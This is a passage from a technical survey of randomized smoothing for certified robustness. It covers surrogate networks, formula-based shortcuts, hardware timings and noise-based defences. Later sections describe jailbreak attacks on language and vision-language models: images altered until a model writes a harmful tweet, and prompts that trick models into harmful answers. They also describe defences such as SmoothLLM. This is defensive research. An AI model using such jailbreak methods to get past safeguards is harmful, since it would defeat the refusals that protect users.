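Reuse saves nothing on a new photograph, because it needs the original network's votes for that exact input. The timings also leave out the first certification. The method therefore suits an engineer who compares many versions of a network on a fixed test set. Certifying the altered network directly gave larger radii than reuse did once it used more than about 70% as many draws as the original certification.

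### Predicting the votes with a second network

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, train a second network to look at a clean photograph and predict how the votes would fall. They made 100,000 draws for each CIFAR-10 image and used the resulting vote shares as training targets. For a new image, the program does the following:

1. It makes 100 real draws and picks a label with PREDICT.
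2. It runs the surrogate once and multiplies the predicted vote shares by 100,000.
3. If the surrogate's leading label matches the one from step 1, it puts the predicted count into the Clopper-Pearson formula as though it came from real draws. Otherwise it abstains.

The surrogate took 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, depending on its size, compared with 11.5 seconds for 100,000 real draws. Making the draws for the training targets took 180 to 190 hours, so the method saves time only after about 58,000 images.

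The surrogates' average results were close to those from real draws. At a sigma of 0.5, the smallest surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 43.1% at radius 0.5 and 22.1% at radius 1.0, compared with 42.7% and 21.9% from real draws. The radii of individual images were much less accurate. At sigmas of 0.25 and 0.5, the surrogates gave about a fifth of all test images a larger radius than 100,000 real draws did, by 27% to 37% on average.

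At a sigma of 0.5, most of the radii that exceed the sampled ones are probably false certificates, affecting far more than the 0.1% of images that an alpha of 0.001 allows. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a radius above the sampled one is not necessarily above the true one, because more draws would raise the sampled radius too. But this explains very little of the excess, because the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 1.5 sigma, which even unlimited draws would typically raise by only about 1%.

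The Clopper-Pearson formula can't prevent this, because it accounts only for random variation in the draws, and the predicted votes were never drawn. Multiplying the predicted shares by a million instead of 100,000 would tighten the bound without adding any evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger mathematical basis. The label keeps PREDICT's guarantee because it comes from real draws.

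### RRISE: a surrogate with a safety margin

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, measures how far its surrogate overestimates p_A and subtracts a safety margin. It needs one network run per input and no noise.

The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier. Park and colleagues retrain only its last layer, on clean images, to predict the vote shares from 10,000 draws per training image. They then calibrate it once on held-out images, using the same idea as conformal prediction sets:

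1. For each held-out image, the surrogate gives its leading label a probability q.
2. The program makes 10,000 real draws and computes a lower bound on the true probability of that label, with failure probability β.
3. It subtracts this bound from q to get the surrogate's excess on that image.
4. It chooses an offset, δ, so that a fraction of about 1 − γ of the excesses are no larger than δ. The offset is never negative.

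For a new image the program runs the surrogate once, returns its leading label and reports a radius of

sigma × Φ⁻¹(q − δ)

If q − δ is one half or less, there is no certificate.

The proof adds two failure probabilities. A new image from the same source as the held-out ones has an excess above δ with probability at most γ, and its lower bound would be wrong with probability at most β. If neither happens, q − δ is a valid lower bound on p_A, so this bound holds with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If q − δ is also above one half, the surrogate's label must match the smoothed classifier's, because two labels can't both have more than half the votes.

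Park and colleagues also changed the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to cross-entropy. Vote shares from a finite number of draws contain random errors. With cross-entropy, these errors cancel out on average in each training step, but with the loss used for Accelerated Smoothing they leave a small bias. The starting weights seem to matter at least as much as the loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, full training with cross-entropy gave an offset of 0.73 when it started from random weights and almost zero when it started from the base classifier's weights. With the older loss, the offsets were 0.98 and 0.42.

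### What RRISE certifies at stricter failure levels

On four image collections, RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy obtained with 10,000 draws. It reaches 70.26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.88% from the draws, and 33.91% on CIFAR-100, compared with 34.75%. But these results use a total failure level (β + γ) of 0.25, so the bound on p_A may be wrong for one input in four.

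Stricter levels need larger offsets, and q can't exceed 1, so the offset limits the radius. The table shows the published offsets and the largest radius each allows.

| Total failure level | Offset, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius, CIFAR-10 | Offset, CIFAR-100 | Largest radius, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.05 sigma | 0.16 | 0.99 sigma |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.08 sigma | 0.44 | 0.15 sigma |
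| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77 sigma | 0.57 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25 sigma | 0.76 | none |

RRISE can't certify any CIFAR-100 images at a failure level of 0.05 or below, but the paper lists the same certified accuracy, 33.91%, at all four levels. So that figure can't be certified accuracy, and is probably the share of images that the surrogate labels correctly. If so, the 0.84-point gap shows that the surrogate's labels are nearly as accurate as those from sampling, but not that it certifies as many images.

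Certified accuracy at the stricter levels can be estimated from other figures in the paper. When the offset is above 0.25, every certified image has a bound between 0.50 and 0.75, and Park and colleagues report how many images fall in this range and how many of those have the right label. At a failure level of 0.01, the estimate is about 55% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0, and about 85% on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it is about 19% at a level of 0.05 and zero at 0.01.

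The usual alpha of 0.001 is barely achievable, because each calibration set had 1,000 images. A set that size can't support a γ below about 0.001, and at that level the offset equals the largest excess among all the images.

### What RRISE's guarantee covers

Unlike alpha in ordinary sampling, RRISE's failure level does not limit the chance of a false certificate for each photograph separately. The surrogate gives a photograph the same q every time, so an overestimated radius stays overestimated however often the user checks it. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the error.

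The failure level is also an average over all inputs, including those that get no certificate. If RRISE certifies half of its inputs at a failure level of 0.25, up to half of its certificates could be false.

RRISE's guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration images, which an attacker can exploit. The surrogate is an ordinary network that processes the input once, without noise. An attacker could alter a photograph until the surrogate assigns high confidence to a label that the smoothed classifier would rarely give, and RRISE would then report a large radius for the wrong label. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when the inputs change, and they suggest monitoring or recalibration. Their experiments do not include attacks on the surrogate.

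Even a correct certificate doesn't guarantee the deployed system's output, because it applies to the smoothed classifier, while the system returns the surrogate's label. If RRISE correctly certifies a penguin photograph to a radius of 0.2, the smoothed classifier will return "penguin" for any attacked version within that distance, but the surrogate could still return "chihuahua". To benefit from the certificate, the system would have to label attacked photographs with real draws, but it can't identify which photographs have been attacked.

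RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating how robust a smoothed classifier is on ordinary photographs than to protecting a system under attack.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate saves computation only after enough queries. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues made 10,000 draws for each of 50,000 training images, or 500 million in total. Retraining the last layer adds only a few percent to this computation. Certifying one new image by sampling takes as many draws as each training image, so RRISE starts to save computation after about as many queries as there are training images: 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

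RRISE needs more queries to break even against methods that already save draws. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives break-even points of 210,000 and 180,000 queries against its two adaptive sampling methods. These figures match the versions with a 5% tolerance on the radius. For the 1% versions, which the paper uses in its main comparison, the same calculation gives about 85,000 and 69,000 queries. Against Voráček's betting method, at 500 draws per yes-or-no answer, RRISE would need about a million queries to break even.

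The initial computation could probably be much smaller. When Park and colleagues trained surrogates on vote shares from only 500 draws per image, the surrogates labelled CIFAR-10 images just as accurately and gave similar radii near the certification threshold. By a rough count that includes the retraining, this would cut the initial computation about tenfold.

### Replacing the network with a formula

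Laplace-Bridged Smoothing needs no surrogate training. It calculates an approximate distribution of the votes from the network's behaviour at the clean photograph:

1. The program runs the network once on the clean photograph. It records the raw class scores and how fast the network's internal features change as each pixel changes.
2. It treats the features as linear functions of the pixels, so that Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the scores. It adds an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
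3. It replaces this Gaussian distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It samples 100,000 lists, counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability, and uses the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

The method's name comes from step 3, where a formula called the Laplace bridge gives the Dirichlet distribution one parameter per class. If μ_k is the mean score of class k, v_k its variance and K the number of classes, the parameter is

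(1 / v_k) × (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k) / K²) × (sum of e^(−μ_j) over all classes j))

A class with a higher score gets a larger parameter, so it tends to have a higher probability. The formula omits correlations between the scores.

Sampling a list of ten numbers takes far less computation than running a network. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 123.5, on an A100 graphics card. The speedup was larger on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certification with a compact network took 1.4 seconds, 494 times faster than with ordinary sampling.

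The paper also reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary sampling. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 0.5.

| Method | Noise in training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary sampling | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

### Why 85.4% cannot be right

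The base classifiers in the first and last rows are both 110-layer networks trained without noise by the same recipe. A certificate at radius 0 requires only a p_A above one half. Ordinary sampling tests this on the network itself and fails to certify only images whose p_A is almost exactly one half or below. By this test, the network usually recognises the right class under noise for only about 8.4% of images.

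Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies the right label for another 77% of images, although the real votes don't support a certificate for them. A valid method with a failure probability of 0.001 could be wrong about roughly one image in a thousand at most. Even if the two rows come from separately trained copies of the network, differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain the gap. The 85.4% therefore can't be a valid lower bound for the smoothed version of this network. The same problem appears on ImageNet, where networks trained without noise reach 0.4% with ordinary sampling and 67.0% with the formula.

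The likely cause is the linear approximation in step 2. Suppose that "penguin" leads "chihuahua" by 4 points on the clean photograph, and that the lead changes by at most 2 points per unit of distance. At a sigma of 0.5, the linear approximation gives the lead a standard deviation of 1, so "penguin" should win 99.997% of the draws. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, as the paper notes, and noise at this sigma has a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. That far from the clean image, a network trained without noise may return "chihuahua" almost every time, and its slope at the clean image does not show this.

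The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one obtained by converting Gaussian scores into probabilities, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the variation in the scores. This theorem covers the accuracy of only step 3 of the method. It assumes that the scores vary little, that the conversion to probabilities has bounded derivatives, and that both distributions are smooth near their mean. The paper argues that small variation is typical of the photographs that matter for certification.

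Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't make the certificate valid. It doesn't bound the error of the linear approximation, and its own error bound contains an unspecified constant that the program never subtracts from p_A. The proof also chooses the Dirichlet distribution by matching its mean and covariance to those of the converted scores, whereas the program uses the formula above. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, so drawing more samples doesn't reduce these other errors.

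Training with noise raises certified accuracy at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4% with ordinary sampling, but slightly lowers the figures from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. If both methods measured the same p_A, their results should move in the same direction. According to the paper, the figures drop because noise training makes the classes less separated and the scores more variable, so the Dirichlet approximation becomes less accurate and more conservative.

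Applying the certificate to the linear approximation instead of the real network doesn't make the certificate valid, because the radius theorem requires the same base classifier for the clean and attacked photographs, and the program makes a new linear approximation for each input.

### Using predictions to plan the draws

A surrogate can still save draws without weakening the guarantee if the program uses it only to decide which draws to make. The certificate then comes from fresh draws, so a wrong prediction from the surrogate may waste computation or lose a certificate, but it can't raise the chance of a false certificate above alpha.

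Suppose a surrogate predicts a p_A of 0.95 for "penguin" and the user wants a radius of half of sigma, which requires a p_A above 0.691. Under a rule fixed in advance, the program can make 50 draws and certify the photograph if at least 45 return "penguin". If the prediction is right, the program certifies the photograph about 96% of the time. If the true p_A is 0.691 or lower, the chance of a false certificate is below 0.0005, whatever the surrogate predicted.

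## What do the draws cost on real machines?

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 draws takes about two minutes on a single graphics card, while predicting its label with 100 draws takes 0.15 seconds. A Raspberry Pi takes four to twelve minutes to certify a tiny CIFAR-10 image. A model that writes text takes far longer per draw, but on an otherwise idle machine, 50 draws can take almost the same time as one.

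### Latency, throughput and total computation

Latency is the time a user waits for an answer. Throughput is the number of answers a machine produces per second. Total computation is the work behind each answer, which we can measure in GPU-seconds, the number of graphics cards multiplied by the seconds they run.

Extra draws can greatly reduce throughput while hardly affecting latency. In Cohen and colleagues' timings, an ImageNet label from 100 draws takes 0.15 seconds, a delay few people would notice. But the card can answer only about seven such requests per second, compared with about 900 if it ran the same network once per photograph, at 1.1 milliseconds per run.

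Draws can run side by side because no draw needs the result of another. A graphics card has thousands of small arithmetic units, and a single image often leaves most of them idle. Software therefore groups many noisy copies into a batch. The card reads the network's weights from memory once per batch and applies them to every copy. Until the arithmetic units are all busy, adding a draw adds almost no delay. Beyond that point, the time grows in proportion to the number of draws. Memory sets a second limit, because the card has to hold intermediate results for every copy in the batch. If B draws fill the machine, then

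time for n draws ≈ (n / B, rounded up) × time for one full batch

B depends heavily on the model. With PixelDP, the card ran only about eight draws in the time one takes. B can be larger for a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The card has to read all the weights again for each token. When it is generating only one answer, these reads limit its speed and leave most of its arithmetic units idle, so dozens of other answers can share the same pass.

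Batching can also keep early stopping from saving time. If a machine takes as long to run 25 draws as 50, stopping after 25 doesn't shorten the wait. It only frees places in the batch for draws on other inputs.

### Measured times for image classifiers

The table gives the time for one certificate with 100,000 draws. The RTX 2080 Ti figures come from Cohen and colleagues (2019). The others come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which timed ordinary sampling as a baseline for its own formula.

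| Machine | Network | Images | Seconds | Milliseconds per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.15 |
| A100 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 0.92 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 33.3 | 0.33 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 690.9 | 6.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | CIFAR-10 | 240.2 | 2.4 |
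| RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 110 | 1.1 |
| A100 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 123.5 | 1.2 |

The A100, a data-centre card, took slightly longer on ImageNet than the RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming card, because it ran a more demanding network. The A100 ran ViT-B/16, a transformer that needs roughly four times as much arithmetic per photograph as the ResNet-50 run on the RTX 2080 Ti. On CIFAR-10, where both cards ran a ResNet-110, the A100 was about one and a half times as fast.

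On the RTX 2080 Ti, a draw took only about seven times as long for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image as for a CIFAR-10 image, even though the ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels. ResNet-110, the network used for CIFAR-10, runs its 110 thin layers one after another, which probably leaves much of the card idle even with a full batch.

Running time also depends on software. Horváth and colleagues used a 110-layer network and 100,000 draws, as Cohen and colleagues did, but needed about 30 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, twice as long. A time in seconds is therefore of little use without the network, the card and n, and even with them it can be off by a factor of two.

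The 2026 tests also timed Voráček's betting method on the A100. It took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet photograph, which is eight times as fast as a fixed 100,000 draws on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on ImageNet. In Voráček's own CIFAR-10 tests, the method reduced the average number of draws by a factor of 25 or more. The settings differed, but smaller batches and pauses to check the votes may partly explain why the running time fell by less than the number of draws.

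### Certifying a whole test set

Park and colleagues calculated that 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the size of the usual test collection, would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A single GPU would need 64 days. They argue that sampling every input from scratch is too slow for systems such as self-driving cars, which have to decide within a strict time limit.

| Draws per photograph | Time for 50,000 photographs on one RTX 2080 Ti |
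| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 hours |
| 10,000 | 6.4 days |
| 100,000 | 64 days |

The first row assumes full batches and leaves out the time to load the photographs.

Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet photographs, which takes about 15 hours for each noise level. For CIFAR-10 they certified all 10,000 test images, which takes about 42 hours per noise level. A sample of 500 gives an estimate of certified accuracy with a typical error of about two percentage points, so a researcher evaluating a model rarely needs to spend the 64 days it would take to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. An operator who wants a certificate for each photograph has to run the procedure on every one.

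Adding cards shortens the wait but leaves the total GPU time unchanged. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports 27.09 seconds per ImageNet photograph for ordinary smoothing on four V100 cards, with batches of 2,000. The usual 100,000 draws would take 50 batches of about half a second each. The four cards together use 108 GPU-seconds per photograph, almost exactly as much as the single RTX 2080 Ti. They would finish the 50,000 photographs in 16 days instead of 64, using 1,505 GPU-hours. With 200 such cards, all 50 batches could in principle run at once, cutting the wait to about half a second for the same 108 GPU-seconds of work.

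Computation done once per photograph, rather than once per draw, adds very little time. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* uses an extra network to choose the noise settings for each photograph, which raised the time by about 1%, from 27.09 to 27.43 seconds.

### Small devices

Phones, cameras and robots often have to classify images without a data centre. The 2026 tests used two small computers to represent such devices. The Jetson Orin Nano has a small graphics processor and about 7.4 gigabytes of memory. The Raspberry Pi 4 has about 3.7 gigabytes, and the software ran only on its four CPU cores. Such devices have too little memory and computing power to batch draws effectively, so each draw adds nearly its full time to the wait.

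SqueezeNet took 21 times as long on the Pi as on the Jetson. On the Pi, ShuffleNet took only about a third as long as SqueezeNet. Both networks are compact, but SqueezeNet's designers mainly wanted few weights, while ShuffleNet's wanted little arithmetic. When a network has to run thousands of times on the same image, the amount of arithmetic matters more than the storage.

Even on these devices, a label takes much less time than a certificate. If time is proportional to the number of draws, a label from 100 draws would take about 0.7 seconds on the Pi with SqueezeNet, 0.24 seconds with ShuffleNet, and less than 0.1 seconds on the Jetson with either of its two networks. A certificate from 1,000 draws would take the Pi between 2.4 and 7 seconds.

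These images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the arithmetic in a network like SqueezeNet grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, 100,000 draws could therefore take the Pi about nine hours, and 100 draws about half a minute. The tested networks were not trained with noise, so their real certificates would be almost worthless, but this doesn't affect the timings.

### The supply of random numbers

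Each draw on an ImageNet photograph needs 150,528 Gaussian values, so a certificate from 100,000 draws uses about 15 billion. Programs normally take them from a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose output looks random.

The certificate is valid only if the noise really is Gaussian. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator. One attack changes a single bit in every 64 inside the generator's code. The paper concludes that current standards for random numbers are inadequate against such attacks. Extra draws offer no protection because they use the same faulty noise, so they only tighten the Clopper-Pearson bound on the class probability under that noise instead of under Gaussian noise.

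### A model that answers in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and writes an answer. Its answers can't be counted as votes directly, because two answers that mean the same thing in different words would count as different labels. Seferis and colleagues solved this in 2025 with an oracle, a second program that sorts each answer into a class.

Their experiment defends against a known attack. The attacker sends a harmful prompt, such as a request for a convincing tweet that COVID-19 is a hoax, together with an image. The model would normally refuse, so the attacker alters the image until the model complies. The defence works as follows:

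1. The program makes n noisy copies of the image at a sigma of 0.5 and leaves the prompt unchanged.
2. LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, writes an answer for each copy.
3. The oracle, the language model Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reads each answer and returns one word to indicate whether it is harmful.
4. The program counts the verdicts and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound and the radius as usual, at an alpha of 0.001.

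If most answers are harmless, the certificate guarantees that no change to the image within the radius can make harmful answers the majority. The smoothing theorem allows a random base classifier, so the guarantee holds even though LLaVA generates its words partly by chance. The certificate does not cover changes to the prompt.

Seferis and colleagues timed this on four A100 cards.

| Draws (n) | Seconds | GPU-seconds |
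| --- | --- | --- |
| up to about 50 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 152 |

The batch formula fits these figures fairly well. With 50 draws per batch, it predicts 3.2 seconds for 100 draws and 32 seconds for 1,000. By the same pattern, 10,000 draws would take about six minutes.

Averaged over the harmful prompts, the radius from 100 draws was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 draws and about half of that from 10,000, close to what the scaling law for image classifiers predicts. Certified accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000 draws and 15% lower than with 10,000. A user who accepts half the radius waits 2.8 seconds instead of six minutes. For one prompt, no number of draws would have produced a certificate, because most answers to the noisy images were harmful. A few draws were enough to predict this, so the full run could be skipped. The radius shrank similarly with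 a second model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters.

The first 50 draws add no delay only if the machine would otherwise be idle. Seferis and colleagues caution that this may not hold in production, where servers batch queries from different users together. Without smoothing, the team's four cards could generate about 50 answers every 1.6 seconds, or 31 per second. With 50 draws per answer, the same cards would serve one user every 1.6 seconds. A busy provider would need about 50 times as many cards to handle the same traffic without making users wait longer.

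Seferis and colleagues expect that doubling the number of GPUs would halve the times. This should hold for 1,000 draws, but it can't for 50 or fewer, because the wait is then the time LLaVA takes to write one full answer.

### What the oracle adds

The oracle runs once per answer, so 100 draws require 100 answers from LLaVA and 100 verdicts from Gemma. Gemma is the larger model, but it probably accounts for well under half of the computation, because it generates only one word per verdict and can process all the words of an answer in a single pass. Seferis and colleagues do not report its running time separately.

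Other kinds of oracle can take much less computation or much more. If the model controls a robot and returns commands such as "gripper-open", the oracle only has to correct typing errors. For free text, it has to check whether each new answer means the same as an earlier one. The procedure may have to compare a new answer with every distinct answer found so far. If 100 draws give five distinct answers, that is up to about 500 comparisons, and if all 100 differ, it is 4,950. These comparisons are also harder to run in parallel, because the list of earlier answers grows as the program runs.

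The oracle makes mistakes too. Seferis and colleagues assume that it mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones with the same probability, e, as it makes the opposite mistake. If a share q of the verdicts is "harmless", the true share is then

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q at 0.90 and e at 0.05, the corrected share is 0.944. The correction can only raise the share as long as q is above one half and e is below one half, so they conclude that a user can safely ignore the oracle's errors.

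That conclusion fails if the two kinds of error differ. Suppose that only 40% of the answers are harmless, and that the oracle labels every harmless answer correctly but mislabels 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 52% of all answers harmless, which is enough for a certificate with 10,000 draws, even though 60% are harmful. Treating the model and its oracle together as the base classifier avoids the assumption, but the certificate then guarantees only the oracle's verdict, which may be wrong. Making that verdict more reliable usually takes a larger oracle, which adds computation to every draw.

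### Several copies of a prompt

Text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, but some defences for language models also use noisy copies. The best-known is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which protects against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and checks each answer for harm. It then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

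With SmoothLLM, the model has to write N answers, one for each altered copy of the prompt. Robey and colleagues usually use at most 20 copies, and their main experiments use between 2 and 10. With 10% of the characters replaced, two copies cut the success rate of one strong attack on the model Vicuna from 98% to 14%, and more than six copies cut it to below 1%. *AlignTree* (2025) ran SmoothLLM with ten copies, as Robey and colleagues recommend, and generated a full answer for each.

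SmoothLLM needs so few copies because it only takes a majority vote between two outcomes and certifies no radius. If each copy gets a safe answer with probability 0.9, a vote among ten copies is safe 99.985% of the time. However, Robey and colleagues derive the per-copy probability from the assumption that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters change, rather than establishing it from the draws.

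*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a bound for any defence of this type. With probability at least 1 − ε, the share of copies that the model refuses is no more than

√(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

below the true refusal probability. For ten copies and an ε of 0.001, this margin is 0.59, so the bound can't guarantee a majority even if the model refuses nine copies in ten on average. It would take 22 copies to do so. The exact binomial calculation shows that ten are enough, so the bound exaggerates the number of copies needed.

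Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead that such defences add to ordinary conversations in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. Of the 11 defences they tested, SmoothLLM increased the amount of generated text the most. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, it raised latency and energy use to more than five times their levels without a defence. Both rose roughly in proportion to the text generated. A filter that only checks whether the prompt looks like natural language added very little. Customers who pay by the token also pay for the answers they never see, and running the copies in parallel does not reduce that bill.

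If the prompt is voted harmless, one variant of SmoothLLM discards the answers to the N altered copies and answers the original prompt. This improves quality but requires N + 1 answers in total.

Robey and colleagues argue that an attacker still needs far more queries than a defender, because the attack they studied takes about 256,000 queries to produce one harmful prompt. They put the defence's advantage at five to six orders of magnitude, a figure that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. Dividing 256,000 by 20 copies gives 12,800, and dividing it by 2 gives 128,000, so four to five orders of magnitude is closer. The comparison also leaves out that the attacker searches once and can reuse the resulting prompt for as long as it works, while the defender generates extra answers for every prompt, including harmless ones.

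## What must be computed while the user waits?

Usually the system needs only enough draws to choose a label, about a few dozen to a hundred. It has to compute a radius while the user waits only if it treats inputs with a small radius differently. Some noise defences need just one draw per answer, but they offer no certificate, and attackers have broken several of them by averaging over the noise.

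| Arrangement | Draws before deployment | Draws per input in use | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certify a test set, then only predict | 50 million for 500 photographs | about 100 | for a known share of inputs |
| Certify every input | none | about 500 to 100,000 | for each certified input |
| Add noise without a certificate | none | 1 to 50 | none |

### Certifying a test set beforehand

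Certifying a photograph measures its robustness without increasing it, because the smoothed classifier keeps its label within the radius whether or not anyone has computed that radius. A system that only uses PREDICT to label photographs therefore benefits from the same theorem as one that certifies every photograph, with about a thousandth of the draws.

Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the classifier's label is correct and no attack within a given radius can change it. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet photographs. If later photographs come from the same source, about 49% of them, give or take four points, will be protected in this way. For each of these, PREDICT returns the right label or abstains, except with a probability of at most alpha. The estimate needs only the original 500 certificates, however many photographs arrive later. Labelling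 a million photographs takes 100 million draws, while certifying them all would take 100 billion.

The operator can't tell from the 49% figure which photographs have this protection. An attacker who can choose which photographs to alter will choose from the other 51%, and may succeed nearly every time. The figure also stops applying if the inputs change, for example if a camera tested by day is then used at night. An attack inside the radius can still force PREDICT to abstain, so fewer than 49% of attacked photographs may get an answer.

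### Certifying an input that may already be altered

A system that certifies every input computes the radius around the photograph it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the received photograph has a certified radius of 0.42, an attacker who altered it by less than 0.42 did not change its label.

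A certificate for the photograph the system receives can't show that the original was within the certified radius. Suppose a penguin photograph has a radius of 0.42 and an attacker makes a change of length 0.80. The system may return "chihuahua" with a certificate of its own. Sampling errors aside, the new radius can't exceed 0.38, because the certified regions around the two photographs have different labels and so can't overlap. An operator who expects attacks up to some length d should therefore accept only labels with a certified radius of at least d. This rule doesn't catch longer attacks, or originals that the smoothed classifier already gets wrong.

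The rule also rejects some correctly labelled photographs. An attack of length d can reduce the computed radius by d, so a photograph is sure to pass only if its original radius was at least 2d. At a sigma of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet photographs correctly to radius 1.0. So if attacks can be up to 0.5 long, only about 37% of photographs are sure to be labelled correctly and accepted.

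An operator needs certificates during use if the system rejects fragile inputs, for example by sending them to a person. An operator may also need them for a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough to operate. If the safety case requires that the system never act on a label that a small attack could have caused, the system has to check every input. If it requires only an average error rate, the offline figure may be enough. Operators don't need online certificates to sort a photo library, compare two models or run any system that returns the same label whatever the radius.

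With early stopping, checking a preset radius often takes only a few hundred or a few thousand draws. Even that is too slow for some uses, such as live video (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*). At 30 frames per second, the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used has time for about 30 draws per frame. If an earlier frame supplies the label to test, 30 draws can certify a radius of at most 0.82 sigma, and only if all 30 return that label.

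### Noise without a certificate

Random Self-Ensemble, the 2017 method from Liu and colleagues, adds noise before each convolution layer and averages the class scores over several noise draws. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 draws per image, against an attack that accounts for the noise while searching for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The attack's setting c controls the weight given to causing an error relative to keeping the change small.

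| Accuracy under attack, by value of c | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90% | 86% | 79% | 67% | 35% |
| No defence | 30% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Using one draw instead of 50 lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points under weaker attacks, and about ten draws were nearly as good as 50. Under very strong attacks, a single draw did better than 50, probably because most draws were then wrong and averaging made the error more consistent. The network also needs the noise during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at prediction time, accuracy dropped to about 20% even without an attack.

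Other defences are meant for attackers who can only send the network inputs and read the scores. The Square attack changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if it reduces the right label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. If noise shifts the scores more than the patch does, the attacker keeps bad changes and discards good ones. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each query and runs the network once. This lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) also reports almost unchanged accuracy and speed. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues,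 2023) adds the noise to the network's internal features instead.

Qin and colleagues point out that a majority vote over many draws would weaken this kind of defence, because it would give the attacker a more accurate signal.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the network's raw outputs by a random factor and leaves the input unchanged. The table compares this method with input noise on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under a Square attack of up to 10,000 queries. Every defence in the table runs the network once per answer.

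| Defence | Accuracy lost | Successful attacks | Average queries per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 points | 100% | 115 |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 0.8 points | 90% | 310 |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.4 points | 79% | 538 |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 points | 60% | 735 |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 points | 43% | 92 |

Scaling never changes the label, so it neither reduces accuracy nor makes any image more robust. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on the undefended network, and each of those examples would still fool the defended one. The 43% therefore measures how hard the examples are to find using the scores.

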